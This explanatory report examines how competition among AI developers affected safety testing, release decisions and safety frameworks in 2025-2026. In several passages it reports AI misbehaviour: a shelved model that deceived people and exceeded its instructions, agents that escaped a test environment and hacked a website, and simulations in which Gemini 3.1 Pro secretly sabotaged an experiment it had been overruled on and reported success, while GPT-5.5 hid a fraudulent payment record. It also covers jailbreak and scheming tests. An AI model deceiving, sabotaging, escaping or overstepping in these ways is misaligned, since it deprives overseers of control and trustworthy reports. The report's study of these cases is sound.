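Google made a similar distinction in 2026, when it told the Future of Life Institute that it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final safety tests and had not mentioned them in the model's summary card. It also said it regarded the earlier Gemini 3 Pro as its last new flagship under its safety framework, the company's published rules on tests and safeguards. OpenAI covered its GPT-6 Sol and Luna models in an appendix to the system card for a third model, GPT-6 Astra. These decisions were not necessarily careless, since repeating every test for a tiny change would waste effort. But if rivals release small upgrades every few weeks, their models could all change substantially between full assessments, and each company decides for itself when a change is big enough to require one.

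A safety report published promptly can also contain errors. OpenAI (2026) published the system card for GPT-6 Astra with the model on 3 September, then corrected some of the card's health results 19 days later because it had set up the original tests incorrectly.

### An open-weight model delayed

Companies also delay models. In July 2025, OpenAI postponed its first open-weight model in years for the second time in four weeks. Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch* reports that the company delayed the model because it wanted more safety tests and could not recall the weights once users had downloaded them. Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, introduced its Kimi K2 model in the same week. OpenAI released its model in early August.

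Choi and colleagues' model predicts this kind of caution, because a company in it has much less reason to rush if it cannot withdraw an unsafe product. OpenAI also gave the open-weight model a more demanding test than usual, training it on biological and hacking tasks to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it. It did not do this for GPT-5.5. It told the Future of Life Institute that testing a version without the usual refusals was appropriate for a model whose weights it does not release.

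### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected organisations so they could secure their software. The model had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in almost every major operating system and web browser. It could write working attacks without human guidance, in some cases for under $50 a run.

Anthropic withheld Mythos from the market but continued to use it internally, so the company stayed in the race to build more capable models. It also put Claude Opus 4.7, which it described as less capable than Mythos, on general sale. Rivals kept releasing models too, and OpenAI had GPT-5.5 on the market by early June.

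Anthropic may have been far enough ahead of its rivals to accept the delay. Epoch AI (2026), in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, put Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, though the practical gain in finding them was less clear. If that lead was real, waiting two months did less harm to Anthropic's position than it would have done to that of a developer level with its rivals. Similarly, in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of an AI race, a larger lead lets the leading team take more safety precautions.

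Anthropic publicly launched Claude Fable 5, a successor with safeguards, in June. The US Commerce Department ordered its suspension within days on national security grounds, and similar restrictions later applied to a new OpenAI model. Release dates in mid-2026 therefore partly reflect government decisions, so a gap between launches does not always mean that a company chose to be careful.

### GPT-6 Astra, delayed and then released

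OpenAI soon faced a decision like Anthropic's. On 7 August 2026 it said that it could not rule out "critical" hacking capabilities, the highest category in its safety framework, in a forthcoming model called Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. Seetharaman reported on 1 September that Astra was significantly more capable than OpenAI's best public model and would need extra layers of protection. The company had another reason for caution because other OpenAI agents had recently escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models.

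OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning, although the extra tests had not cleared it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirms that Astra met the critical threshold, meaning that with suitable tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The company had strengthened its protections and offered the model to businesses first so they had time to repair their own systems.

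Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compares the rollout with Anthropic's handling of Mythos and describes OpenAI as trying to regain the initiative from its rival. The two descriptions are compatible, because a staged release lets a company announce that it has the best model while keeping it away from most potential attackers for a few weeks. Anthropic's example may also have made it easier for OpenAI to restrict a launch without looking slow, although the published accounts do not establish a causal link.

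### GPT-6.1 Astra, never released

The clearest case of restraint came later that month, when OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had been releasing models quickly, with GPT-6 Astra at the start of September and GPT-6 Sol and Luna a few weeks later (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October and expected the model to be much better at working without human help. The Wall Street Journal reported the cancellation on 28 September, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day.

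Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave two reasons for shelving the model, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The model showed what the company considered high levels of deception, and it went beyond its instructions without checking back. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, adds that it did worse than the previous model on two tests, which measured whether it stayed within its authorised task and whether it reported its own actions accurately.

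OpenAI had strong financial reasons to release the product. Six days earlier, Mills (2026) had reported in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public at valuations of several trillion dollars and were under pressure to justify those valuations with steadily better models. OpenAI's decision shows that a developer can withhold a finished product even under heavy competitive pressure.

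It is weaker evidence that developers will protect outsiders at their own expense. Businesses don't want an AI agent that opens applications without permission and then misreports what it has done. These faults endanger the public, but they also drive customers away, so developers have a commercial reason to fix them. A better test would be how a developer handles a model that pleases its users but endangers everyone else.

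OpenAI's commercial loss was probably modest, because it still had a new and competitive product to sell. GPT-6 Astra was less than four weeks old, and OpenAI had said that it surpassed Anthropic's best models.

### Grades for nine companies

Individual launches are hard to compare because each company describes different tests. The Future of Life Institute tries to put the companies on one scale. For its July 2026 index, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. The last two columns give the grades for testing models and for sharing information. The information-sharing grade is the closest to a transparency score.

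| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | C+ | C+ | C+ | B+ |
| **OpenAI** | C+ | C | C+ | B− |
| **Google DeepMind** | C | C | C+ | B− |
| **Meta** | D | D+ | D+ | D+ |
| **Z.ai** | D | D− | F | D |
| **Alibaba Cloud** | D− | D− | F | D |
| **xAI** | D | F | D− | D |
| **DeepSeek** | D | F | F | D− |
| **Mistral** | not graded | F | F | D− |

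Of the eight companies graded both times, four received lower grades, three received the same grade and only Meta received a higher one. Part of the decline reflects weaker promises rather than weaker tests. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that reviewers criticised four of the companies for softening earlier commitments to pause development.

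The grades are expert opinions about mostly published material. Four of the 37 indicators are sets of benchmark results, which measure how models behave. Most of the others concern what a company has disclosed, promised or organised, so a company that tested its models very well but published little would score badly. A company also gains credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns buyers that the scores do not certify how safely a model performs in use.

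The grades are also not independent evidence about racing, because some of the graders already believe racing does harm. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, says in the institute's summary that the capabilities race has become more extreme and that companies now plan to release systems even when doing so is demonstrably unsafe.

The five US developers in the table sell to many of the same customers and have the same rivals, yet their grades in the index run from C+ to F. Over the same seven months, Meta improved and xAI got worse. These differences count against the view that competition forces every company down to the same level. Companies apparently have considerable freedom to choose how much safety work to do, or at least how much to disclose. The leaders in capability also have the best grades. Their lead may let them be more careful, or weaker companies may be cutting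 safety to catch up, but nine companies are too few to tell.

### Which tests companies report

The grading sheets are more informative than the grades because they list the tests each company describes. In mid-2025, only three of seven companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, according to the summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). By June 2026, Meta had published a detailed report on its Muse Spark model, with tests of hacking, biological risks and the ability to automate AI research. The sheets contain nothing on automated AI research for the other five companies.

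Reported testing has therefore spread to at least one more developer during a period of intense competition. But human uplift trials, the slowest kind of test, seem to have become less common. In these trials, researchers give some volunteers an AI model and others only ordinary tools, then compare how well each group does on a task, such as one related to making a biological weapon. This can show whether a model adds to what people could already do, but it takes time because the volunteers have to do the work.

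Anthropic ran uplift trials for Claude Opus 4.6 but not for Opus 4.7. OpenAI has not mentioned a randomised trial in its system cards since GPT-5. Google mentioned none in its card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, although an outside laboratory had included the earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro in one. Companies could be dropping tests that do not fit a faster schedule, or they could have decided that a slightly improved model did not justify a new trial. Anthropic could point out that it had already examined Mythos, a stronger model than Opus 4.7.

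The sheets also cover whether outside testing finished before internal use began. OpenAI said that outside experts finished testing GPT-5.5 after many of its teams were already using the model, while outside tests of Muse Spark were complete before Meta allowed broad internal use. Outside tests that finish after internal use begins can still protect customers, but they come too late to address the risks of the capability race, such as a model that sabotages research inside the company. None of the nine companies reported an independent review of whether its dangerous-capability tests were accurate and well designed.

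### Safety staff, money and computing power

Companies disclose much less about what they spend on safety. The Future of Life Institute asked each one how many full-time technical staff work mainly on AI safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams but gave no numbers. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, reported 20 to 30 people in 2025 and more than 10 in 2026. These figures don't establish a cut in staff, because the first covered three teams, including one that trains models after their initial training, and the second covered a new safety centre. Outsiders who count staff from published research will miss people who work on safety part of the time or do not publish.

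In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a team working on the control of future superintelligent systems. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to that amount, and OpenAI dissolved the team that month. Even if OpenAI had kept the pledge, it would have been a falling share of the company's total, because it covered only computing power secured by mid-2023.

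The largest sum in the companies' survey answers is the $25 billion that the OpenAI Foundation has committed to curing disease and to technical work to help society cope with AI. The foundation promised to invest at least $1 billion of this within a year of March 2026. Because this is a charity's commitment and part of it is for medicine, it does not show how much OpenAI spends on testing its own models.

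The rewards companies offer outsiders for finding faults are the easiest amounts to compare. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new method that defeats its safeguards against harmful biological questions. OpenAI offered $25,000 for a similar discovery in GPT-5.5, and Google pays up to $20,000 for faults in its AI products. Meta pays up to $30,000, but only for privacy and security problems. xAI excludes the behaviour of its models from its rewards. These differences show what each company wants outsiders to look for. All the rewards are trivial compared with the spending on expanding AI, which Goldman Sachs, cited by Mills, estimates will exceed $7 trillion over five years.

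Without better figures, no one can say whether safety investment is rising or falling. Suppose a developer spends $200 million of a $2 billion budget on safety, and a few years later $600 million of $12 billion. Its safety spending has tripled, but safety's share of the budget has fallen from 10 to 5 percent. If the main safety problems, such as building a good test for biological risks, cost a fixed amount to solve, the public is better off. If each increase in capability creates new problems that are just as expensive to solve, the public is probably worse off.

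### Would the companies have tested longer without rivals?

The timing of a launch soon after a rival's announcement is weak evidence of a rush, because releases are now so frequent that many will coincide by chance. If five developers each released a model every 60 days on independent schedules, any one launch would have about a 65 percent chance of falling within a week, before or after, of at least one rival's release. The evidence is stronger for Bard, which followed years of restraint, and for GPT-4o, where employees described the pressure of a fixed date.

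The known cases are also a biased sample. Employees have more reason to tell a journalist about a test that their managers cut short than about one that went well. Cases of restraint can stay hidden too. OpenAI did not confirm that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra until a newspaper reported it, and companies may have abandoned other models without the public finding out.

Even a complete list would not show what a company would have done without competitors. OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4, when no other company had a comparable chatbot on the market, and about a week testing some later models. Competition increased between those releases, but OpenAI also automated its tests, gained experience, acquired hundreds of millions of users who expected new features, and began to release smaller upgrades more often. A monopolist might have shortened its tests for any of these other reasons.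 A shorter schedule also need not mean many fewer tests, as with the structural biologists in Hill and Stein's survey.

The record is stronger evidence that a company can hold back even when it has several rivals. In 2026 OpenAI had at least four credible competitors in the United States and many cheaper ones elsewhere, yet it delayed one model and cancelled another. But those models were more dangerous than GPT-4o, and governments were watching more closely, so the contrast with 2024 does not show that rivalry had stopped mattering.

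Developers could settle part of the question by publishing, for each release, the date they finished training the model, the hours that people and machines spent testing it, and the tests they planned but did not run. Researchers could then check whether developers test less when a rival's launch is near.

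## Company rules and staff testimony about rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish safety frameworks that set out what each company may do if its competitors are less careful. These frameworks offer some evidence of how rivals affect safety decisions, which is useful because outsiders cannot observe how long a company would have tested a model if it had no rivals.

### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

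OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals with "severe harm", meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI promises to put strong safeguards in place before it releases any model with "high" capability in biology and chemistry, hacking or AI self-improvement. A model with "critical" capability needs safeguards during development too.

The clause on rivals applies if another developer builds or releases a model at one of these levels without comparable safeguards. OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" in that area. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, and then meet three conditions:

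- The change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI acknowledges the change publicly.
- OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the rival's, and it shares information to prove this.

OpenAI's reason is that a rival's unguarded model raises the danger for everyone and limits what OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. If a terrorist group can get equally good help from another company's unguarded model, a strict filter on ChatGPT protects few people. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' crowded market, firms that keep racing reason the same way.

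Each company can apply this reasoning separately, so small increases in risk can add up. Suppose a careless rival's model gives attackers a 10 percent chance of success, and each further company that relaxes its safeguards adds half a percentage point. Ten such companies would raise the chance to 15 percent, even though each could call its own contribution small.

The third condition limits how far safety standards can fall. Two companies with this clause could not keep lowering each other's standards, because neither could drop below the other. The least careful developer's standards set the minimum, and if they improve, OpenAI has to stay above them.

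Rivals also influence OpenAI's decisions less obviously. Before a release, a group of its leaders called the Safety Advisory Group judges whether the model's safeguards are sufficient. The group considers, among other things, the "baseline risk from other deployments", which depends on what similar models other companies have released and how well those companies protect them. The three conditions do not apply to this judgement, although OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases.

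Competitors' models can change the safeguards OpenAI requires, but they should not affect how it classifies a model's biological capability. A model counts as "high" if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021, so dangerous models from competitors would not lower the classification of OpenAI's next model.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute. A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, makes the more basic criticism that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it specifies so little about how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. OpenAI also decides for itself whether it has met the conditions, and outsiders can check this only through the information it shares.

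### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic used to have a stricter rule. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. This commitment did not depend on what other developers did.

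Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, ended that arrangement. Anthropic now separates the measures it plans to take whatever its rivals do from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen.

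In place of the general promise, an appendix lists three situations in which competitors affect what Anthropic must do.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay a model? |
|---|---|---|
| **It has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one** | To make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
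| **All competitors that have or will soon have such a model have strong safety measures** | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
| **A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at no greater cost** | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

"Highly capable" originally meant that a model could compress two years of AI progress into one. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, a model qualifies if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automated research.

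The table has no row for a close race against a careless rival. This case worries people most, and Anthropic does not promise to delay in it. Anthropic's first commitment matches Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's prediction that a developer with a larger lead can be more cautious.

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. If it goes ahead partly because rivals' models are dangerous anyway, it must use the report to compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected the decision, and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison played a major role, the board and a separate body of trustees must approve the report. OpenAI may relax its safeguards only if the overall risk does not meaningfully rise, whereas Anthropic may proceed at a risk it openly calls high if it believes the benefits justify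 it.

### Reasons for the change

An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. Anthropic (2026) gave a fuller explanation in its announcement: tests had not clearly shown whether models were dangerous enough to trigger stricter rules, politicians had turned against regulation, and one company could hardly meet the strictest requirements alone.

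The last problem, security against the most capable state hackers, would exist even for a company with no rivals. Anthropic quotes a RAND report that describes such security as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies.

Tests are unclear partly because developers release new models so quickly. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial of how much its models help with biological work, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. If developers released models less often, a trial could at least finish while its results still applied to the latest model.

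*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical commentary on the change, reports that many people who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. It also questions why anyone else should make such a promise if Anthropic cannot. In Anthropic's defence, the policy had always allowed for revision, including when other developers were not making similar commitments. But a promise does little to reassure rivals if the company can withdraw it when it becomes too burdensome. In Choi and colleagues' 30 percent example, a believable promise to wait is enough to prevent a rush, so a loss of credibility could make a race more likely.

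### The statement against Anthropic

Criticism of Anthropic grew before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced the "MisAnthropic Statement" the day before the sale. The signatories object that Anthropic warns self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, adds that the organisers cite Anthropic's February decision to drop unilateral commitments to pause.

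More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They included prominent AI safety researchers, but also Beff Jezos, a leading figure in a movement that wants AI to advance faster. People who disagree about whether AI should slow down can agree that a company's branding is misleading, so the number of signatures is little evidence either way on whether competition lowers safety.

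The statement is also consistent with Anthropic's first place in the Future of Life Institute's rankings, because a company can be more careful than all its competitors and still be building something too dangerous. Anthropic defends itself largely by comparison with competitors, while its critics object to the absolute level of risk.

### More developers, more exceptions

Google DeepMind made a similar reservation in its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, which warned that the company's adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. That wording is broader than OpenAI's clause, which covers only the area in which a rival has released a dangerous system. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, warns in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* that "race conditions" can lead to reckless decisions. Reviewers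 for the July 2026 safety index complained that softer promises have become common.

These rules become weaker as the number of developers grows. Suppose each rival independently has an 80 percent chance of keeping strong safeguards. The chance that all rivals are careful, which would require Anthropic to match their strong measures, falls from 80 percent with one rival to 41 percent with four. One careless rival is enough to trigger OpenAI's clause, and the chance of having at least one rises from 20 to 59 percent.

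That effect comes from structural competition, because it depends on how many developers there are and how careful they are, not on who releases first. It is a reason to think that the number of developers may itself affect safety. But the clauses only permit companies to do less, and are not evidence that any company has done so. Careful developers could also weaken the effect by persuading the least careful one to improve.

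In one case, a rival replaced a company that refused a customer's demands. Axios reports that Anthropic would not let the US government use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the Defense Department cut its use of Claude. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics thought its agreement left broad room for military use. The government wanted fewer restrictions, and having a second supplier helped it get them. But Anthropic gained something from refusing, because its app rose to the top of Apple's download charts.

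### What 1,171 employees signed

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, concerns the automation of AI research. The signatories write that companies and countries face "intense competitive pressure" to keep going unless others slow down too. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for controlling the pace, but they do not ask for an immediate slowdown.

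Many of the signatories help decide how fast their companies move. They include Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. The statement is therefore good evidence that decision-makers feel pressure from rivals. These signatories also create much of the pressure they describe, since each company's speed gives the others a reason to hurry.

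Some signatories added personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted the labs to start designing ways to coordinate without waiting for the government. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, worried that new models every couple of weeks could outpace efforts to reduce their risks.

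The statement does not mention customers, market share or release dates. Earlier staff complaints were more often about products. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote publicly that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". He later joined Anthropic and signed the 2026 statement. Daniel Kokotajlo also left OpenAI in 2024 over safety. He told Mills that companies have since invited him to speak to their employees, who he says have continual "conflicted feelings" about whether to stop.

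Resignations can be hard to interpret. After Jacob Coxon resigned in 2026, Amodei said in an interview that Coxon's concerns were not primarily about Anthropic, but Coxon rejected that description almost immediately. *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) recounts the exchange as part of a broader argument that AI leaders use their rivals as an excuse.

### Pressure or excuse?

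In a post, So8res accepts that a company might do some good by building dangerous technology more safely than its competitors. But So8res argues that a company that chooses this role has a duty to do everything in its power to change the circumstances that supposedly force it to race. Tegmark goes further, telling Axios that the companies themselves are to blame for the race because they spent years stalling broad regulation when they could have pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law.

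Statements about pressure cannot settle this dispute, because a company has reason to blame its rivals whether or not they affected its decision. Such statements also do not measure the pressure. One company might cut its tests from 60 days to 55 because of a rival, and another might cut them from 60 to 5, but managers at both could truthfully say they felt intense pressure.

Companies' actions when restraint hurts their business are better evidence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a commercial race to the bottom "very real" but writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. If that is true, the pressure is strong but a company can sometimes resist it. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause development even when its policy did not require a pause.

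Anthropic used some of that freedom in November, when it postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to safety-related projects. Amodei wrote that no particular incident had caused the delay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. Investors did not punish the company for the delay at first, but this is little evidence of whether they would tolerate a delay of a year.

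News reports disagreed about what Anthropic had postponed. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models, while Rojas reports a delay in pretraining that leaves current products on sale. Holding back releases would slow product competition, whereas delaying pretraining slows the capability race, even if customers notice nothing for months.

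### If the strongest models stay inside

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that by November 2026, many employees at the two companies no longer believed that their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. The report draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. They describe models that are far more powerful than the public ones and difficult to control even in internal tests, though some insiders think the problem is fixable. The report does not establish how many employees share the fear.

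Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models*, lists three options under discussion: keeping future frontier models for internal use, selling narrower products with limited outside access, or stopping the training of more powerful models. Only the third option would directly end the capability race.

A company that kept its models internal would not have to rush to launch them. Criminals also couldn't misuse the models unless someone stole them. But the company could still use each model to help build the next. Selling less could even speed up its research by freeing chips, at least until it needed the lost revenue.

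Anthropic told Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Its policy warns that AI systems used extensively within AI companies could manipulate how their successors are trained and the evidence people use to judge their safety.

A rule that requires three months of testing before release would not apply to a model that is never released. Existing company rules do cover such models, though not always quickly. OpenAI's framework covers important agents that the company deploys only internally. Anthropic must publish a discussion of an internal model's risks within 30 days of deciding that the model could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. During that time, Anthropic could use the model to help build its successor.

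Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reports that under a new rule Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones. If a developer would otherwise produce a new internal model every eight weeks and could make no progress during the wait, it would produce about 5.2 models a year instead of 6.5. The real slowdown would be smaller, because researchers could keep using the previous model during the wait.

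Secrecy would also make it harder for rivals to trust one another, as it does in Fudenberg and Koh's model. If the strongest models never reach the market, each company has to guess how far ahead the others are, and a company that overestimates their lead may speed up to close a gap that doesn't exist.

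## How several rival developers can raise safety, and where that fails

Rival developers can make one another safer, even though secrecy between them can speed up a race. Having several developers lets customers and staff leave a careless company for a rival, and lets companies copy each other's precautions and test each other's models.

### How many frontier developers there are

By the strictest measure, there are three frontier developers. In early 2026, Goldstein and Salib counted OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with xAI as a possible fourth, and the first three still had the strongest public models in December. The investors' post that described a five-company race in mid-2026 used a looser test, counting US companies whose models were credible competitors. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) lists models from nine companies as the current frontier, four American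 and five Chinese. Its full sample covers 67 models from 21 providers.

Users are concentrated on a few products. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage market share and adding the results. The May 2026 shares for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude (46, 27.7 and 10.3 percent) give a total of about 3,000, roughly the total for three companies of equal size. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market with a total above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

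The markets that supply AI developers are also concentrated. Narechania and Sitaraman's *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that Nvidia had between 80 and 95 percent of the market for the graphics chips used in AI, and that three companies dominated cloud computing.

How many developers matter depends on the danger. Only a few companies could win a race to be first. But a reckless developer six months behind the leaders will soon have models that can do whatever harm the leaders' models can do today, so all nine companies on Chen's list, and probably some others, matter for that risk.

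### Customers who can leave

Rinehart (2026) argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that the pressure to release new models has also given companies a strong reason to build better tools for finding faults in those models. His main example is Petri, an automated auditor from Anthropic. One AI model holds long, realistic conversations with the model being tested, trying to draw out deception, sabotage or flattery, and another model scores the result. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, said the company now had an "alignment metric to hill-climb on", meaning a score that engineers can work to improve. Misalignment scores fell sharply during 2025, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all making progress.

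Competition may not be the cause, since xAI faced the same rivals and Rinehart calls it "a different story altogether". He also warns that the trend may not continue when models become much more capable.

Customers can force a quick response. When ChatGPT began flattering its users in April 2025, they complained, and OpenAI's chief executive promised on a Sunday that some fixes would arrive the same day. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, tested ChatGPT for flattery in May and still got very strange results.

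But customers cannot punish a developer for a fault they do not see. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated AI laboratory in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment and a manager overruled it. The model secretly replaced some of the experiment's data with zeros, so that the run would finish normally but change nothing, and then reported success. It admitted this only when the manager asked pointed questions. In 20 runs of the scenario, the model interfered 19 times and hid what it had done 11 times.

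Customers may also want a model to do something harmful. In another simulation, GPT-5.5 worked on the laptop of a founder who was closing his company. It sent 11 investors a payout figure that the company's lawyer had not approved, and it removed the record of a $35,000 payment to the founder's own account. It refused only when he asked it to rewrite the board minutes. In a different run, it recognised the fraud and disobeyed him by warning the investors. A dishonest founder would prefer a model that behaved as it did in the first run, just as New York drivers preferred lenient garages.

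### Copying each other's precautions

Anthropic uses "race to the top" for the idea that one careful company can raise the standard for all. If that company shows it can be careful and still compete, customers, regulators and job applicants will expect the same care from its rivals. Safety frameworks are the usual example. Anthropic published one in September 2023, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI later published their own.

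In *Don't rely on a "race to the top"* (2025), Adler accepts that competition can bring some improvements but points out that Meta took 17 months to follow Anthropic. Pressure to be safer doesn't guarantee that every developer will become safe enough, and a single developer that falls short could still cause a disaster. Adler therefore wants minimum safety practices for all frontier developers.

Meta's timing also suggests that governments helped spread frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, Meta and other companies promised to publish frameworks before another summit in February 2025, and Meta published its own that month. Anthropic's example may have shown governments what to ask for, but the slower companies had a deadline as well as a rival to copy. Companies can also copy a rival that weakens its framework, and several frameworks had become weaker by 2026.

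A forum post, *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom* ("p doom" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe), argues that voluntary precautions can backfire because reckless labs move ahead when cautious labs adopt safety methods that slow them down. The gap then widens because more capable labs also improve faster. If a safety method slows one of two evenly matched labs by 20 percent, that lab will be nearly five months behind after two years, even before counting the leader's faster improvement.

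Competition is likely to spread some safety methods faster than others, depending on what they cost and whom they protect. An automated audit that finds faults customers dislike may pay for itself, so even a reckless lab has reason to use it. A lab has less reason to run a months-long trial with human volunteers, which delays the product and mostly protects outsiders.

### Testing each other's models

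Rivals know enough to notice when a competitor's tests are poor. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, publicly criticised the tests that Anthropic had used to rule out dangerous ability in AI research. In the summer of 2025, the two companies ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, and both relaxed some safeguards that would have interfered with the testing.

OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in four areas and compared them with its own models, including o3 and o4-mini, two reasoning models that work through a problem before answering.

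| Area | Anthropic's Claude 4 models | OpenAI's reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| **Keeping to the developer's instructions when a user tries to override them** | Best of all the models tested | o3 slightly behind |
| **Resisting "jailbreaks", prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training** | Weaker | Stronger |
| **Avoiding invented facts** | Refused up to 70 percent of the questions | Refused less often but invented more |
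| **Avoiding scheming, or secretly working against the user** | Sonnet 4 did well, Opus 4 less well when reasoning | o3 did well, o4-mini poorly |

Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for misuse, flattery, sabotage and self-preservation. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that no model seemed seriously misaligned, but GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini helped with misuse more readily than o3 and gave detailed instructions for making drugs.

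The exchange gave each company tests that it had not designed around its own products. Some of Anthropic's covered subjects outside OpenAI's usual priorities, such as whistleblowing and bizarre behaviour. OpenAI's results also show how a company's own tests can mislead. In one jailbreak test, Claude matched o3 only after researchers allowed for mistakes by the automatic grader. In the test of conflicting instructions, OpenAI reused hostile prompts that people had found by attacking other models, so Claude's good score may partly reflect that no one had looked for its own weak points.

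The tests could not have prevented a dangerous release, because all the models were already public. The cooperation was also fragile. According to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*, a digest of the Techzine article, Anthropic soon revoked OpenAI's special access in a dispute over its terms of use.

Independent testers can do much of this testing without a commercial interest in the result. A rival's advantage is its strong motive to find faults, but that motive is also a reason to distrust its rankings. Lynch and colleagues, who include Anthropic researchers and one from the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested 14 models from six developers in 2026. They refined the laboratory scenario mainly on Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and they warn that a low score for another model may only mean that they had not found the version that would make it misbehave.

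### Do models from different companies make different mistakes?

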